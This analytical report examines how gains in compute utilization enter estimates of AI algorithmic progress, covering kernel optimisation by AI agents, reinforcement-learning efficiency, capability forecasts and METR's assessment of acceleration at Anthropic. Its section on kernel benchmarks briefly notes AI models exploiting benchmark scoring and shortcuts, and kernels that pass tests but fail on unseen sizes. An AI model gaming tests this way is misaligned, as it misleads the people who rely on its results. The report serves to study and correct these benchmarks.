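In a passage Byrnes quotes, Amodei gives the example of a compute multiplier of 2, which lets a developer reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that leading companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. He says that progress has probably sped up a lot since the 2020 figure of 1.68 times a year, and that this figure leaves out "efficiency and hardware". He guesses that the rate is now 4 times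 a year.

It is unclear whether Amodei's estimate of 4 includes cheaper chips. If it does, much of the increase from 1.68 since 2020 could come from counting more sources of progress. Multiplying 1.68 by 1.38 for better price-performance and by 1.1 for utilization gives 2.55, so better data and faster algorithmic progress would have to contribute only another factor of 1.57 to reach 4.

If Amodei's factor of 4 leaves out hardware, utilization's share of it depends on which of two comparisons he had in mind, but it is less than half in both. Between successive large runs, utilization has grown by a factor of at most about 1.2 a year, which would be 13% of a fourfold gain on a logarithmic scale. Well-tuned software on unchanged chips has typically become 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, and if Amodei counts a gain of that size every year, the share rises to between 19% and 34%.

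Byrnes doubts the figure of fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold in seven years. He reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000-fold, but he credits changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, with less than tenfold. Better data and methods for handling long texts could add to this, but he suspects that Amodei also counts some optimization twice.

One of his examples is a developer that runs at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has more traffic between chips, so utilization falls to 40%, and engineers work until it is back at 60%. Amodei might call this a compute multiplier of 1.5. If the developer doubled the number of chips, there are three ways to do the accounting:

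| Method | Growth in compute | Algorithmic gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two real runs | 2 (twice the chips, 60% each time) | 1 | 2 |
| Compare with the old software on the new cluster | 1.33 (twice the chips, 40% instead of 60%) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mix the two | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The developer's chips deliver twice as many FLOP as before, so the correct total is 2. An analyst can credit the engineers with a factor of 1.5 and still reach that total only by recording the compute that the cluster would have delivered without their work. Hardly anyone does this, because published compute figures already include the recovered utilization. Byrnes would therefore count gains in utilization as compute.

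His other example is a new chip that supports a shorter number format. Engineers make training work in that format, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might count this as algorithmic progress, but an outsider would see a developer switch to chips with more peak FLOP per dollar and count the gain as hardware progress. A forecaster who calculates compute growth from the new chips' peak speed and multiplies it by Amodei's rate would count the factor of 1.3 twice.

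One reader of the essay pointed out that Amodei gives 4 times a year as the current rate, not a seven-year average, and that many more researchers now work on the problem. Byrnes accepted the correction but said he would be surprised if progress were much faster than in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to make. Another reader assumed that Amodei's multipliers include better data, since developers use algorithms to filter it. Including data would make 4 times a year much easier to believe, and there is some support for this in the experiments by Patel and Han, in which the gain from data was more than three times the gain from models. Byrnes replied that Amodei's wording doesn't suggest that the multipliers include data.

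Double counting is a stronger objection to how people use Amodei's figure than to the figure itself. The passage gives a single rate at which costs fall, which involves no double counting until someone multiplies it by growth in training compute. Byrnes's first example would not even be a gain over time in Amodei's terms, because the developer pays as much per FLOP after the repair as it did before buying the chips. Amodei doesn't say whether he measures each multiplier against last year's costs or against what the company would have paid without the improvement, and the passage is consistent with both.

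### What made nanochat 600 times cheaper than GPT-2

Nanochat is a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. It matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to the figures in Byrnes's essay, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 rented TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, for a total of about $43,000. Training nanochat takes 3 hours on eight H100s and costs $73. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold reduction might break down as follows:

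| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Kernels, parallelism and other optimization | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Only the hardware factor rests on an independent trend, a rise in FLOP per dollar of about 30% a year. The others are guesses that make the product come out right. Still, the split shows how far the measured rate of progress depends on what an analyst includes, even for a single pair of models:

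| What the analyst measures | Reduction | Progress per year over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 600 times | 2.5 times |
| Hours of rented TPUs or GPUs | 224 times | 2.2 times |
| Dollars, after removing cheaper hardware | 100 times | 1.9 times |
| FLOP | 40 times | 1.7 times |
| FLOP, with the same data | 5 times | 1.3 times |

Including utilization raises the estimated rate of algorithmic progress from 1.7 to 1.9 times a year. Including cheaper hardware raises it by more, and leaving out data lowers it by much more.

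The factor of 2.5 for optimization is plausible but hard to check. It would fit a rise in utilization from 20% to 50%, and GPT-3 ran at about 20% a year after GPT-2. But GPT-3 ran on GPUs, and a reader of the essay argued that TPUs, which GPT-2 used, usually get closer to their peak speed. If so, GPT-2 may have started from a higher figure, and optimization may have contributed less. If utilization rose only from 35% to 50%, the factor would be 1.43, and other causes would have to account for the rest of the factor of 600.

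## How much utilization can still rise, and AI systems that write kernels

Utilization has hardly changed between large training runs since 2022. Most runs leave half or more of their chips' peak speed unused, so in principle better software could still make training several times as fast on the same chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such gains must run out, and rejects the idea that optimization could give a factor of 10 after two years, 100 after four and 1,000 after six.

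### The ceiling argument

The argument has four premises, the last of which Byrnes leaves implicit:

1. The chips, the model and the training method stay the same.
2. Utilization is a share of peak speed, so it can't exceed 100%.
3. A number takes at least one bit.
4. Software can speed up an unchanged training run only by raising utilization, shortening the number format or losing less time to failures and waiting.

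If all four premises hold, the total gain is finite. The second is true by definition, provided the FLOP count is right. The third limits the length of numbers but doesn't directly limit the speed of arithmetic. On Nvidia's GB300, for example, 4-bit multiplications run six times as fast as 16-bit ones, although the numbers are only four times shorter. But any chip supports a few formats at fixed speeds, so the gain from switching between them is still limited.

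How much utilization can still rise depends on where it starts and which limit applies. The table uses three limits for an H100: its full 16-bit peak, the 80% of peak that large matrix multiplications typically reach, and the 74% that remains when a long, heavy load slows the chip's clock.

| MFU now | Possible speedup to 100% | To 80% | To 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
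| 55% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Even the last column is optimistic, because a training run does more than multiply large matrices. A well-run dense model at 40–55% utilization is unlikely to gain much more than 1.5 times without a change of format.

Shorter number formats could, in theory, increase speed further. If speed rose in proportion as numbers shrank from 16 bits to one, a 16-bit run at 40% MFU could become at most 40 times as fast, with a factor of 2.5 from full utilization and 16 from the shorter format. A more realistic limit is 80% of the GB200's 4-bit peak, which would make the run 8 times as fast, though any loss in model quality from coarser rounding would offset some of that gain.

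The growth rate determines how soon the ceiling matters. If optimization alone supplied Amodei's overall rate of 4 times a year, it would use up a factor of 8 in 18 months and a factor of 40 in less than three years. At Epoch AI's estimate for utilization, 1.1 times a year, going from 40% to 80% would take about seven years. By this argument, optimization cannot be the main source of fast, lasting progress, but it could still bring slow gains for some time.

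### New chips, larger clusters and redesigned models

The first premise is the weakest, because developers keep changing their chips and models. Byrnes accepts this and calls optimization a never-ending stream of work, in which engineers recover the utilization lost with each change.

The gains from these recoveries can compound without limit, even though utilization can't exceed 100%. If every new generation of chips lowered utilization by the same factor as the move from the A100 to the H100 did in tests by Fernandez and colleagues, and engineers recovered the loss each time, their gains over ten generations would multiply to about 45-fold. Utilization would still be where it started, so multiplying the growth in compute by 45 would count the gains twice.

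Developers can also design the model to suit the chip. Reflection AI used attention heads of size 256 in early versions of Beam, but while moving to Blackwell chips it found that FlashAttention-4 had a correctness problem at that size. It switched to heads of size 128, which more kernels support, and saw no loss of quality in its experiments. Such choices can raise utilization toward the 100% ceiling but not past it. If a redesign also lets the model learn more from each operation, that part of the gain is algorithmic progress, and the ceiling doesn't apply to it.

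Mixtures of experts reduce the arithmetic a model needs, but they also lower utilization somewhat. Utilization could improve later, though some of that improvement may be impossible while the model stays sparse.

### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining is also a shrinking part of training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, software or another model scores the attempts (called rollouts), and training makes successful behavior more likely. Beam's main RL campaign ran for about four weeks on up to roughly 10,500 GPUs. That is up to 290,000 GPU-days, about twice the 135,000 used for its pretraining.

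According to Reflection AI, the campaign used between 3.9 and 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU, so about 80–84% of its GPUs were generating text. *ReFlow* (2026), which describes a system for RL training, likewise reports that generation can take around 80% of training time.

Generating text uses a chip's arithmetic circuits poorly because the model produces one token at a time, and for each new token the chip must read the active parameters from memory. In BF16, a parameter takes two bytes and contributes two operations per token, so a chip working on one text does about one operation per byte. An H100 needs about 300 to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Generating 60 texts at once raises the ratio to at most 60, a fifth of what the H100 needs. Larger batches help further, but the chip must also read a separate set of stored attention keys and values for each text.

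A rough calculation shows how low utilization might be. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. Suppose training takes a fifth of the time and runs at 40% MFU, and generation takes the rest. Generation then does a third as much arithmetic as training but takes four times as long, so its utilization is about 3%, and the average for the whole process is about 11%.

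The 11% estimate assumes that the model trains once on every token it generates, and it leaves out the arithmetic for reading prompts and tool results. In Beam's RL runs, the model could reuse stored results for over 94% of its input, but for much of the time it still read more new input tokens than it generated. Chips process input in large blocks, which uses them more fully than generating tokens does, so utilization in runs like Beam's could be well above 11%.

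Waiting wastes more time. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of another RL system, explains that when generation and training take turns, a batch is complete only after its slowest attempt finishes, and most GPUs sit idle until then. An asynchronous system keeps generating while the trainer works on attempts that have already finished. Recent tests show how much this and related changes can save:

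- *MOLT* (2026) reports that 12,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs took 164.77 hours in turns and 68.55 hours asynchronously, a gain of 2.4 times.
- In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), running both stages at once on separate GPUs cut the time per step from 1,164 to 572 seconds on software-engineering tasks, a gain of 2.0 times.
- *CTRL* (2026) runs training and generation at the same time on the same GPUs. It was 1.11 to 2.24 times as fast as the better of two asynchronous systems. On eight H100s, with the training code held fixed, the new layout was 1.10 times as fast as giving each stage four GPUs.

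A drawback of asynchronous training is that the model learns from text that a slightly older version of itself produced. In the MOLT test, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 6,000 updates was 48.80%, only slightly below the 48.91% reached when the stages alternated.

Once the stages overlap, the slower one sets the pace. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) gives an idealized formula:

throughput = the smaller of (training speed × share of GPUs for training) and (generation speed × share of GPUs for generation)

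Suppose an RL cluster could train on 400 batches an hour if all its GPUs did training, or generate 100 if they all did generation. The best split gives 80% of the GPUs to generation, and the cluster then completes 80 batches an hour. Doubling training speed and rebalancing the GPUs raises this to 89, while doubling generation speed raises it to 133. A faster training kernel therefore speeds up this kind of RL much less than it speeds up pretraining.

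Training, rather than generation, is sometimes the bottleneck. On eight GPUs, the system that AREAL-DTA improves on ran fastest with six GPUs for training and two for generation. When texts shared a beginning, its generation software reused the work of processing that beginning, but its training software repeated the work for each text. After AREAL-DTA removed much of this repetition, the best split was three GPUs for training and five for generation.

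RL therefore probably has more room for improvement than pretraining, and gains of around 2x are still common. Like the early gains in pretraining, they come from removing large, obvious waste. But an RL system can eliminate the wait for the slowest attempt only once, and memory bandwidth will keep generation well below the chip's peak unless batches become very large.

### AI systems that write kernels

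AI systems now do some of this engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which language models propose programs, automated tests check and score them, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which programs to develop further. The agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini, Google's main language model. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

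The difference between the two figures follows from Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs at 1.23 times its old speed takes 19% less time. Given the overall saving, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time before, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. In a run that spends a tenth of its time on attention, a speedup of that size would save about 2.5% of the total time.

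Much larger gains on individual kernels have been reported for later systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta whose kernels for advertising models ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions. Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, reports that a Google system averaged a 2.32-fold speedup over human-written versions of eight production TPU kernels, and a 1.58-fold speedup on a benchmark of 50 tasks.

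SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from Nvidia, contains 235 kernel problems from models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. *WarpSpeed Approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reports that in May, after one day of search, an AI system's kernels ran an average of 2.24 times as fast as the benchmark's optimized baselines. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) reports an average of 4.40 times on the 209 public problems in November. The two averages may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest fast improvement.

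Since no kernel can run faster than the chip allows, a kernel can become 4.4 times as fast at the same task only if it was running at less than 23% of that limit. Large matrix multiplications, which do most of the arithmetic in training, often reach 80% of peak already, which leaves room for a speedup of at most 1.25 times in the same number format. An average speedup over many kernels also gives a rarely used operation as much weight as one that takes half of the training time.

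The largest gains are often in text generation. Import AI (2026) describes a test in which code written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran 18.71 times as fast as optimized PyTorch on a workstation GPU. Its code did all the work for each token in a single kernel, while the other high-scoring entries used 4 to 14. The same approach would save far less in pretraining, where kernels process thousands of tokens at once.

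### Flaws in kernel benchmarks

KernelBench, an older and widely used benchmark, tests whether a model can write a faster version of a PyTorch program. Its scores can be misleading.

**Some tasks had shortcuts.** *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding* summarizes a study in which METR removed 45 low-quality tasks. One kind asked for the average of a softmax's outputs. These always add up to 1, so the average depends only on how many there are, and a kernel can return the right answer without computing the softmax. Other tasks had outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer could pass. METR also added 14 tasks from newer models. On the resulting set, its agent sped up kernels by an average of 1.81 times, at about $20 per task.

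**Timing can be wrong.** If a test runs a kernel repeatedly on the same data, the data may stay in the chip's cache, which makes the kernel look faster than it would in real use. *PACEvolve* (2026) changed KernelBench's timing program to fix this and to prevent models from exploiting the scoring. It also fixed the GPU's clock speed to reduce random variation. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) points out that noise in the baseline's time can greatly distort a speedup, because a speedup is a ratio. It also criticizes KernelBench's usual summary, the share of kernels that pass a chosen speedup threshold, because a kernel that barely passes counts as much as one that is ten times as fast.

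**The baseline may be slow.** KernelBench compares kernels with PyTorch code that runs operations one at a time. Automatic fusion alone might therefore provide part of the reported gain, as it did for Motif Technologies' PolyNorm kernel.

**A kernel may work only on the sizes in the test.** *Metal-Sci* (2026) had AI models write scientific kernels for an Apple chip and then tried them on sizes the models had not seen. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7's kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the original on the known sizes but gave wrong results on a new one. Kernels by two other models still worked and were more than 17 times as fast.

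Tests of a complete training run avoid some of these problems, because a fast kernel with wrong results will usually damage the model.

### AI agents and whole training runs

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists separate tests for writing kernels and for speeding up the training of a language model. On the second kind of test, Claude Mythos 5 made a small model train 69.61 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Better utilization could explain all of that gain only if the original program ran at no more than about 1.4% of what the hardware allowed. So either the original program was extremely slow, or the new one also did less arithmetic or used a faster number format. In both cases, the result is weak evidence of how much a large run that already reaches 40% utilization could improve.

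In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from a much better program. They asked AI agents to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed quality on one A100. The agents could change the model, the optimizer and the code, and could run up to 100 experiments per search, each with at most 10 minutes of training. The best search with Claude Opus 5 cut the time from 600 to 210 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. The best search with GPT-6 Astra reached 240 seconds.

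The original program processed 399 million tokens at 239 million FLOP each in those 600 seconds. That is about 159 TFLOP/s, or 51% of the A100's 16-bit peak. Perfect utilization would have made it only about twice as fast, so at least a factor of 1.4 must have come from elsewhere, mainly from needing fewer FLOP. The quality target was also slightly easier than what the original program achieved. When agents are free to change everything, they soon have little utilization left to gain and must improve the algorithm instead.

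### Does automation raise the ceiling?

For a given chip, model and number format, AI-written software has the same upper limit on utilization as human-written software. The clearest advantage of using AI is that it shortens development. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks to days, and KernelEvolve reports a reduction from weeks to hours.

Reaching the ceiling sooner adds only modestly to a cluster's total compute. Suppose a developer uses a cluster for two years, and engineers raise utilization steadily from 30% to 45% in the first year and keep it there in the second, for an average of about 41%. If AI agents reached 45% on the first day, the cluster would deliver only 9% more compute over the two years. If the rise were instead from 20% to 60%, the gain would be 20%. The developer could use agents on the next cluster too, but the gains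 wouldn't compound, because that cluster would again deliver only 9% or 20% more compute than it would have without them. Agents would contribute more if they reached a level that engineers never would have, such as 60% instead of 45%, but that would also be a one-time gain, of a third.

Automated kernel writing still takes time and human review. Dumoulin ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited the search. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports that the cloud company Together AI requires an engineer to approve every change its agents make before the change is used. The company's own tests, which covered running models rather than training them, show up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on an AMD chip.

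Making kernels easier to write could matter more for what developers choose to train. Reflection AI changed the size of Beam's attention heads partly because the old size lacked good kernels. If agents can write a fast kernel for any design within days, developers can pick designs that learn more from each operation, even if no one has optimized them before. They can also use a wider range of chips. For instance, KernelEvolve writes kernels for Meta's own chips, which are absent from language models' training data, by giving the models a description of the hardware.

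AI systems can also raise a chip's peak performance. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent proposed an unusual circuit that Google has built into its next generation of TPUs. Training could get faster on such a chip even if utilization stayed the same or fell. Analysts would then count the agent's contribution as better hardware, just as they would count a more efficient model design as algorithmic progress.

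## Whether capability forecasts account for utilization

Forecasts of AI capabilities usually project training compute, multiply it by the expected gain from better algorithms and data, and estimate when the product will be large enough for some milestone, such as AI that can do AI research by itself. Most forecasters either assume utilization is fixed or leave it out. Utilization has hardly changed between large training runs since 2022, so this simplification has probably shifted their dates by only months.

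### Fixed assumptions and missing terms

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast known as the biological anchors report, which used the human brain to estimate how much compute a transformative AI system would need and when a developer could afford it. To calculate the price of a FLOP, Cotra assumed that training gets about a third of the chips' peak speed. That assumption has held up well. If the true figure was 45%, Cotra underestimated compute per dollar by a factor of only 1.35.

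The assumption about algorithms mattered far more. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given performance to halve about every two and a half years, a 16-fold gain over a decade. A threefold gain each year would instead reach about 59,000-fold over the same period. Ho's post for Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that, because of this underestimate, the report's median date of around 2050 may have been more than a decade too late.

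Several later models are built on effective compute, including Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, Epoch AI's GATE model of automation and the economy, and the timelines model the AI Futures Project built after its AI 2027 scenario. A modeler who takes hardware growth from peak speeds and software progress from studies that count FLOP will leave utilization out of both.

The forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research within about two years, come close to doing this. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on hardware, measures chips in H100-equivalents, according to their peak speed. The leading company's compute grows about 3.4 times a year. Faster chips contribute a factor of 1.35, more chip production 1.65, and the company's rising share of the world's chips 1.5. Better utilization contributes nothing. To convert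 chips to FLOP, Dean uses fixed values:

| What Dean is estimating | Assumed utilization |
|---|---|
| Growth in the leading company's total compute | 40% |
| The company's compute budget, 2024–2027 | 30% |
| Pretraining | 35% |
| Post-training | 20% |
| Serving users | 10% |

Each of these is reasonable, but the mix of work changes over the period. Dean expects post-training to rise from 40% of training in 2024 to 95% in late 2027. With the table's values for the two stages, average training utilization would fall from 29% to 21%, but the compute budget uses 30% throughout.

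The scenario's last two training runs are almost entirely post-training. With the chips and months Dean gives, each run could do about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP at peak speed. Dean estimates 10²⁸ FLOP for each, or about a third of peak. At the 20% utilization he assumes for post-training elsewhere, each would do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

For the AI systems that do research in the scenario, Dean counts memory bandwidth instead of FLOP, because bandwidth usually limits text generation. This choice doubles his estimate for the company's custom chips in 2027, since 4,000 of them would equal 400,000 H100s in peak speed but 800,000 in bandwidth.

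For software progress, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes for an update to AI 2027's timelines, draws on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which it gives as 2.5 to 2.8 times a year. That estimate counts FLOP, so it excludes gains in utilization. To the extent that the timelines depend on it, they omit those gains rather than count them twice.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has no separate term for utilization either. It projects the largest training run from the cost of the cluster, FLOP/s per dollar and training time. In its median scenario, these three factors together keep training compute growing at its historical rate, a factor of 4.6 a year. Epoch AI based that rate on estimates of the compute used in real training runs, so it already includes whatever utilization contributed, at least where Epoch AI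 had good data. A forecaster who extrapolates such a trend needs a separate term only if utilization is likely to change faster or slower than before.

*The Case for More Fine Grained Tracking of Compute for AI* objects more broadly that analysts track peak FLOP/s although chips deliver much less. If chips deliver a constant fraction of their peak, delivered compute grows as fast as peak compute. Peak figures can still mislead when comparing developers, because two companies with identical clusters would differ fivefold in delivered compute if one ran at 50% of peak and the other at 10%.

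### The cost of an omission in months

Suppose a milestone requires a fixed amount of effective compute, which grows by a factor of g each year. If utilization turns out to be k times as high as the forecaster assumed, the milestone arrives earlier by:

months gained = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

Training compute has grown 4.17 times a year in Epoch AI's data. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, g is 12.5, and a one-off doubling of utilization brings the milestone forward by about 3.3 months. With growth in compute alone, the same doubling is worth about 5.8 months. The table also includes Ho's best guess for software progress, 10 times a year:

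| Rise in utilization | Months gained, compute alone | Algorithms at 3 times a year | Algorithms at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 35% to 50% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 times | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 times | 9.2 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 20 times | 25 | 14 | 10 |

Byrnes's figure of 20 times in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies only when the chips are unchanged and the first program was carelessly written, so the last row is far outside the range seen across successive large runs. Even that row amounts to little more than a year at the middle rate.

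The formula also applies when utilization is lower than forecast. If Dean's leading company reached 20% utilization instead of 30%, it would fall about four months behind the forecast, given growth of 3.4 times a year.

A steady rise in utilization matters even less. If utilization grows by a factor of 1.1 a year, it accounts for about 4% of combined growth on a logarithmic scale. For a milestone five years away, leaving utilization out makes the forecast about two months too late, and counting it twice makes the forecast about two months too early.

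Uncertainty about software progress matters much more than uncertainty about utilization. Ho's 80% interval for software progress is 2 to 50 times a year. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, a milestone that needs 100,000 times today's effective compute would take 5.4 years at the low end of that interval and 2.2 years at the high end. That difference of about three years is larger than any plausible error in utilization could cause.

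These figures depend on fast growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency. If shortages of power and chips slowed compute growth to 2 times a year, and algorithms improved by only 1.5 times a year, doubling utilization would be equivalent to 7.6 months of progress. Utilization would then deserve more attention from forecasters than it gets now.

### Feedback loops in AI research

The calculation above also assumes a steady growth rate. Some researchers expect growth to accelerate sharply once AI systems can do AI research, because better AI would speed up the research that improves it. They call this a software intelligence explosion if it happens through algorithms and data, without more chips.

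Ho explains that the outcome depends largely on the returns to software research, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

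Better utilization lets the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments. The next table shows what happens if utilization doubles at the start, in a case where the first doubling of efficiency would otherwise take six months:

| Returns (r) | Utilization | Months for each of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unchanged | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 |
| 2 | Doubled | 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 |
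| 0.5 | Unchanged | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 0.5 | Doubled | 3, 6, 12, 24 |

Doubling utilization halves every interval, so utilization matters more here than in a forecast with steady growth. Higher utilization can make a feedback loop start sooner and run faster, but it can't sustain the loop, because only r determines whether the intervals shrink and utilization doesn't change r.

Utilization also cannot exceed 100%. A developer that starts at 40% has room for only 1.3 doublings, while a gain of five orders of magnitude takes almost 17. Utilization has more room to improve in text generation, but the same limit applies.

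Past gains in utilization can also distort estimates of r. Suppose an analyst measures software progress by the cost of training, adjusted for chip prices, and finds a gain of 3 times a year, of which utilization contributed a factor of 1.1. Removing utilization would lower the estimate of r by about 9%, for example from 1.05 to 0.96. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and their uncertainty is much larger than 9%. Still, an analyst who wants to know whether the loop can sustain itself should leave out utilization gains, because they are bound to end.

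Ho's February 2026 post avoids this problem by defining software progress per training FLOP. He discusses two corrections to earlier estimates of r. The first, from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes an explosion look more likely. Earlier estimates relied on software progress of 3 times a year, which now seems too low. Ho says that his own figure of 10 times should raise r several-fold. (In the simplest version, r is the logarithm of annual software progress divided by the logarithm of annual growth in cumulative effort, so moving from 3 to 10 would roughly double it.)

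The second correction would instead lower the forecasts. Much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations, such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with training compute. In earlier forecasting models, this progress comes from research effort, although developers got it partly by training larger AI models. If so, automated researchers with a fixed supply of training compute would make slower progress than forecast.

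Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to think, but he still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. He also points out that the compute bottleneck may not apply to better data, so AI systems might sustain rapid progress by building better training environments.

If training compute is the bottleneck, as Ho suspects, doubling utilization would allow a training run twice as large on the same chips. After that, the developer would face the same bottleneck again.

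Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the case for a faster takeoff. Cotra, who now works at METR, starts from METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and works backward to how much AI must be helping the researchers:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, those gains must grow more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
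2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter about equally, labor must increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models. Cotra argues that better models will speed up researchers further, and that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR argued more modestly that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as before AI.

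Utilization complicates the first step of Cotra's argument. If Anthropic measures compute in chip-hours, faster kernels count as better algorithms. Some of the acceleration would then come from higher utilization, which has an upper limit, so extrapolating the acceleration would overstate future progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

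software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below half. Utilization would also affect this calculation, because doubling it on the chips that run experiments would multiply the pace of software progress by 2^0.45, an increase of about 37%, without any new chips. An analyst who counted only chips would probably credit the extra progress to labor.

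Other limits have nothing to do with FLOP. According to Epoch AI's research listing, *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. The same page lists a November 2025 article in which Ho and Parker Whitfill call for experiments because the existing debate rests on weak data. Such experiments could measure utilization separately with little extra effort, by recording both the chip-hours and the FLOP that each model needed.

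### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence on acceleration, but its public version doesn't separate better utilization from other gains.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

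METR may have seen enough data to separate the sources of progress. Anthropic gave it data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the evidence that METR couldn't describe, and notes that the public version gives no figures for individual stages of training.

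METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This also rules out utilization as an explanation if METR measured the FLOP used to train each model, but not if it measured chips, chip-hours or spending.

A rough calculation limits how large that part could be. Suppose Anthropic's effective compute had been growing 12.5-fold a year, and the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast as before, effective compute would have to grow about 120-fold a year, an additional factor of nearly 10. If utilization doubled within the year, it would supply about 30% of that additional growth on a logarithmic scale. If the earlier growth was 42-fold a year, which combines Epoch AI's trend with Ho's figure of 10 times a year, the share would be about 20%.

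A doubling of utilization in one year would be surprising in pretraining but less so in reinforcement learning, where recent systems have often gained that much. So better utilization could explain a modest part of the acceleration, but probably not most of it.

The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarizes it, the policy has a threshold that the company reaches when capabilities progress twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, provided that the cause is plausibly AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. If AI agents write kernels that double utilization, the gain fits both categories, because AI did the work and the result is more compute.

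Large accelerations in AI progress would be hard to achieve through better utilization alone. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled general forecasters 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast at some point by 2029. If effective compute were already growing 12.5-fold a year, doubling utilization would supply only about 14% of the extra growth, on a log scale, needed to keep up the faster pace for one year.

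### Thresholds in training FLOP

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. Higher utilization changes neither these thresholds nor the amount of computation a given model needs. A run that requires 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays below the EU's threshold whether it takes two weeks or four.

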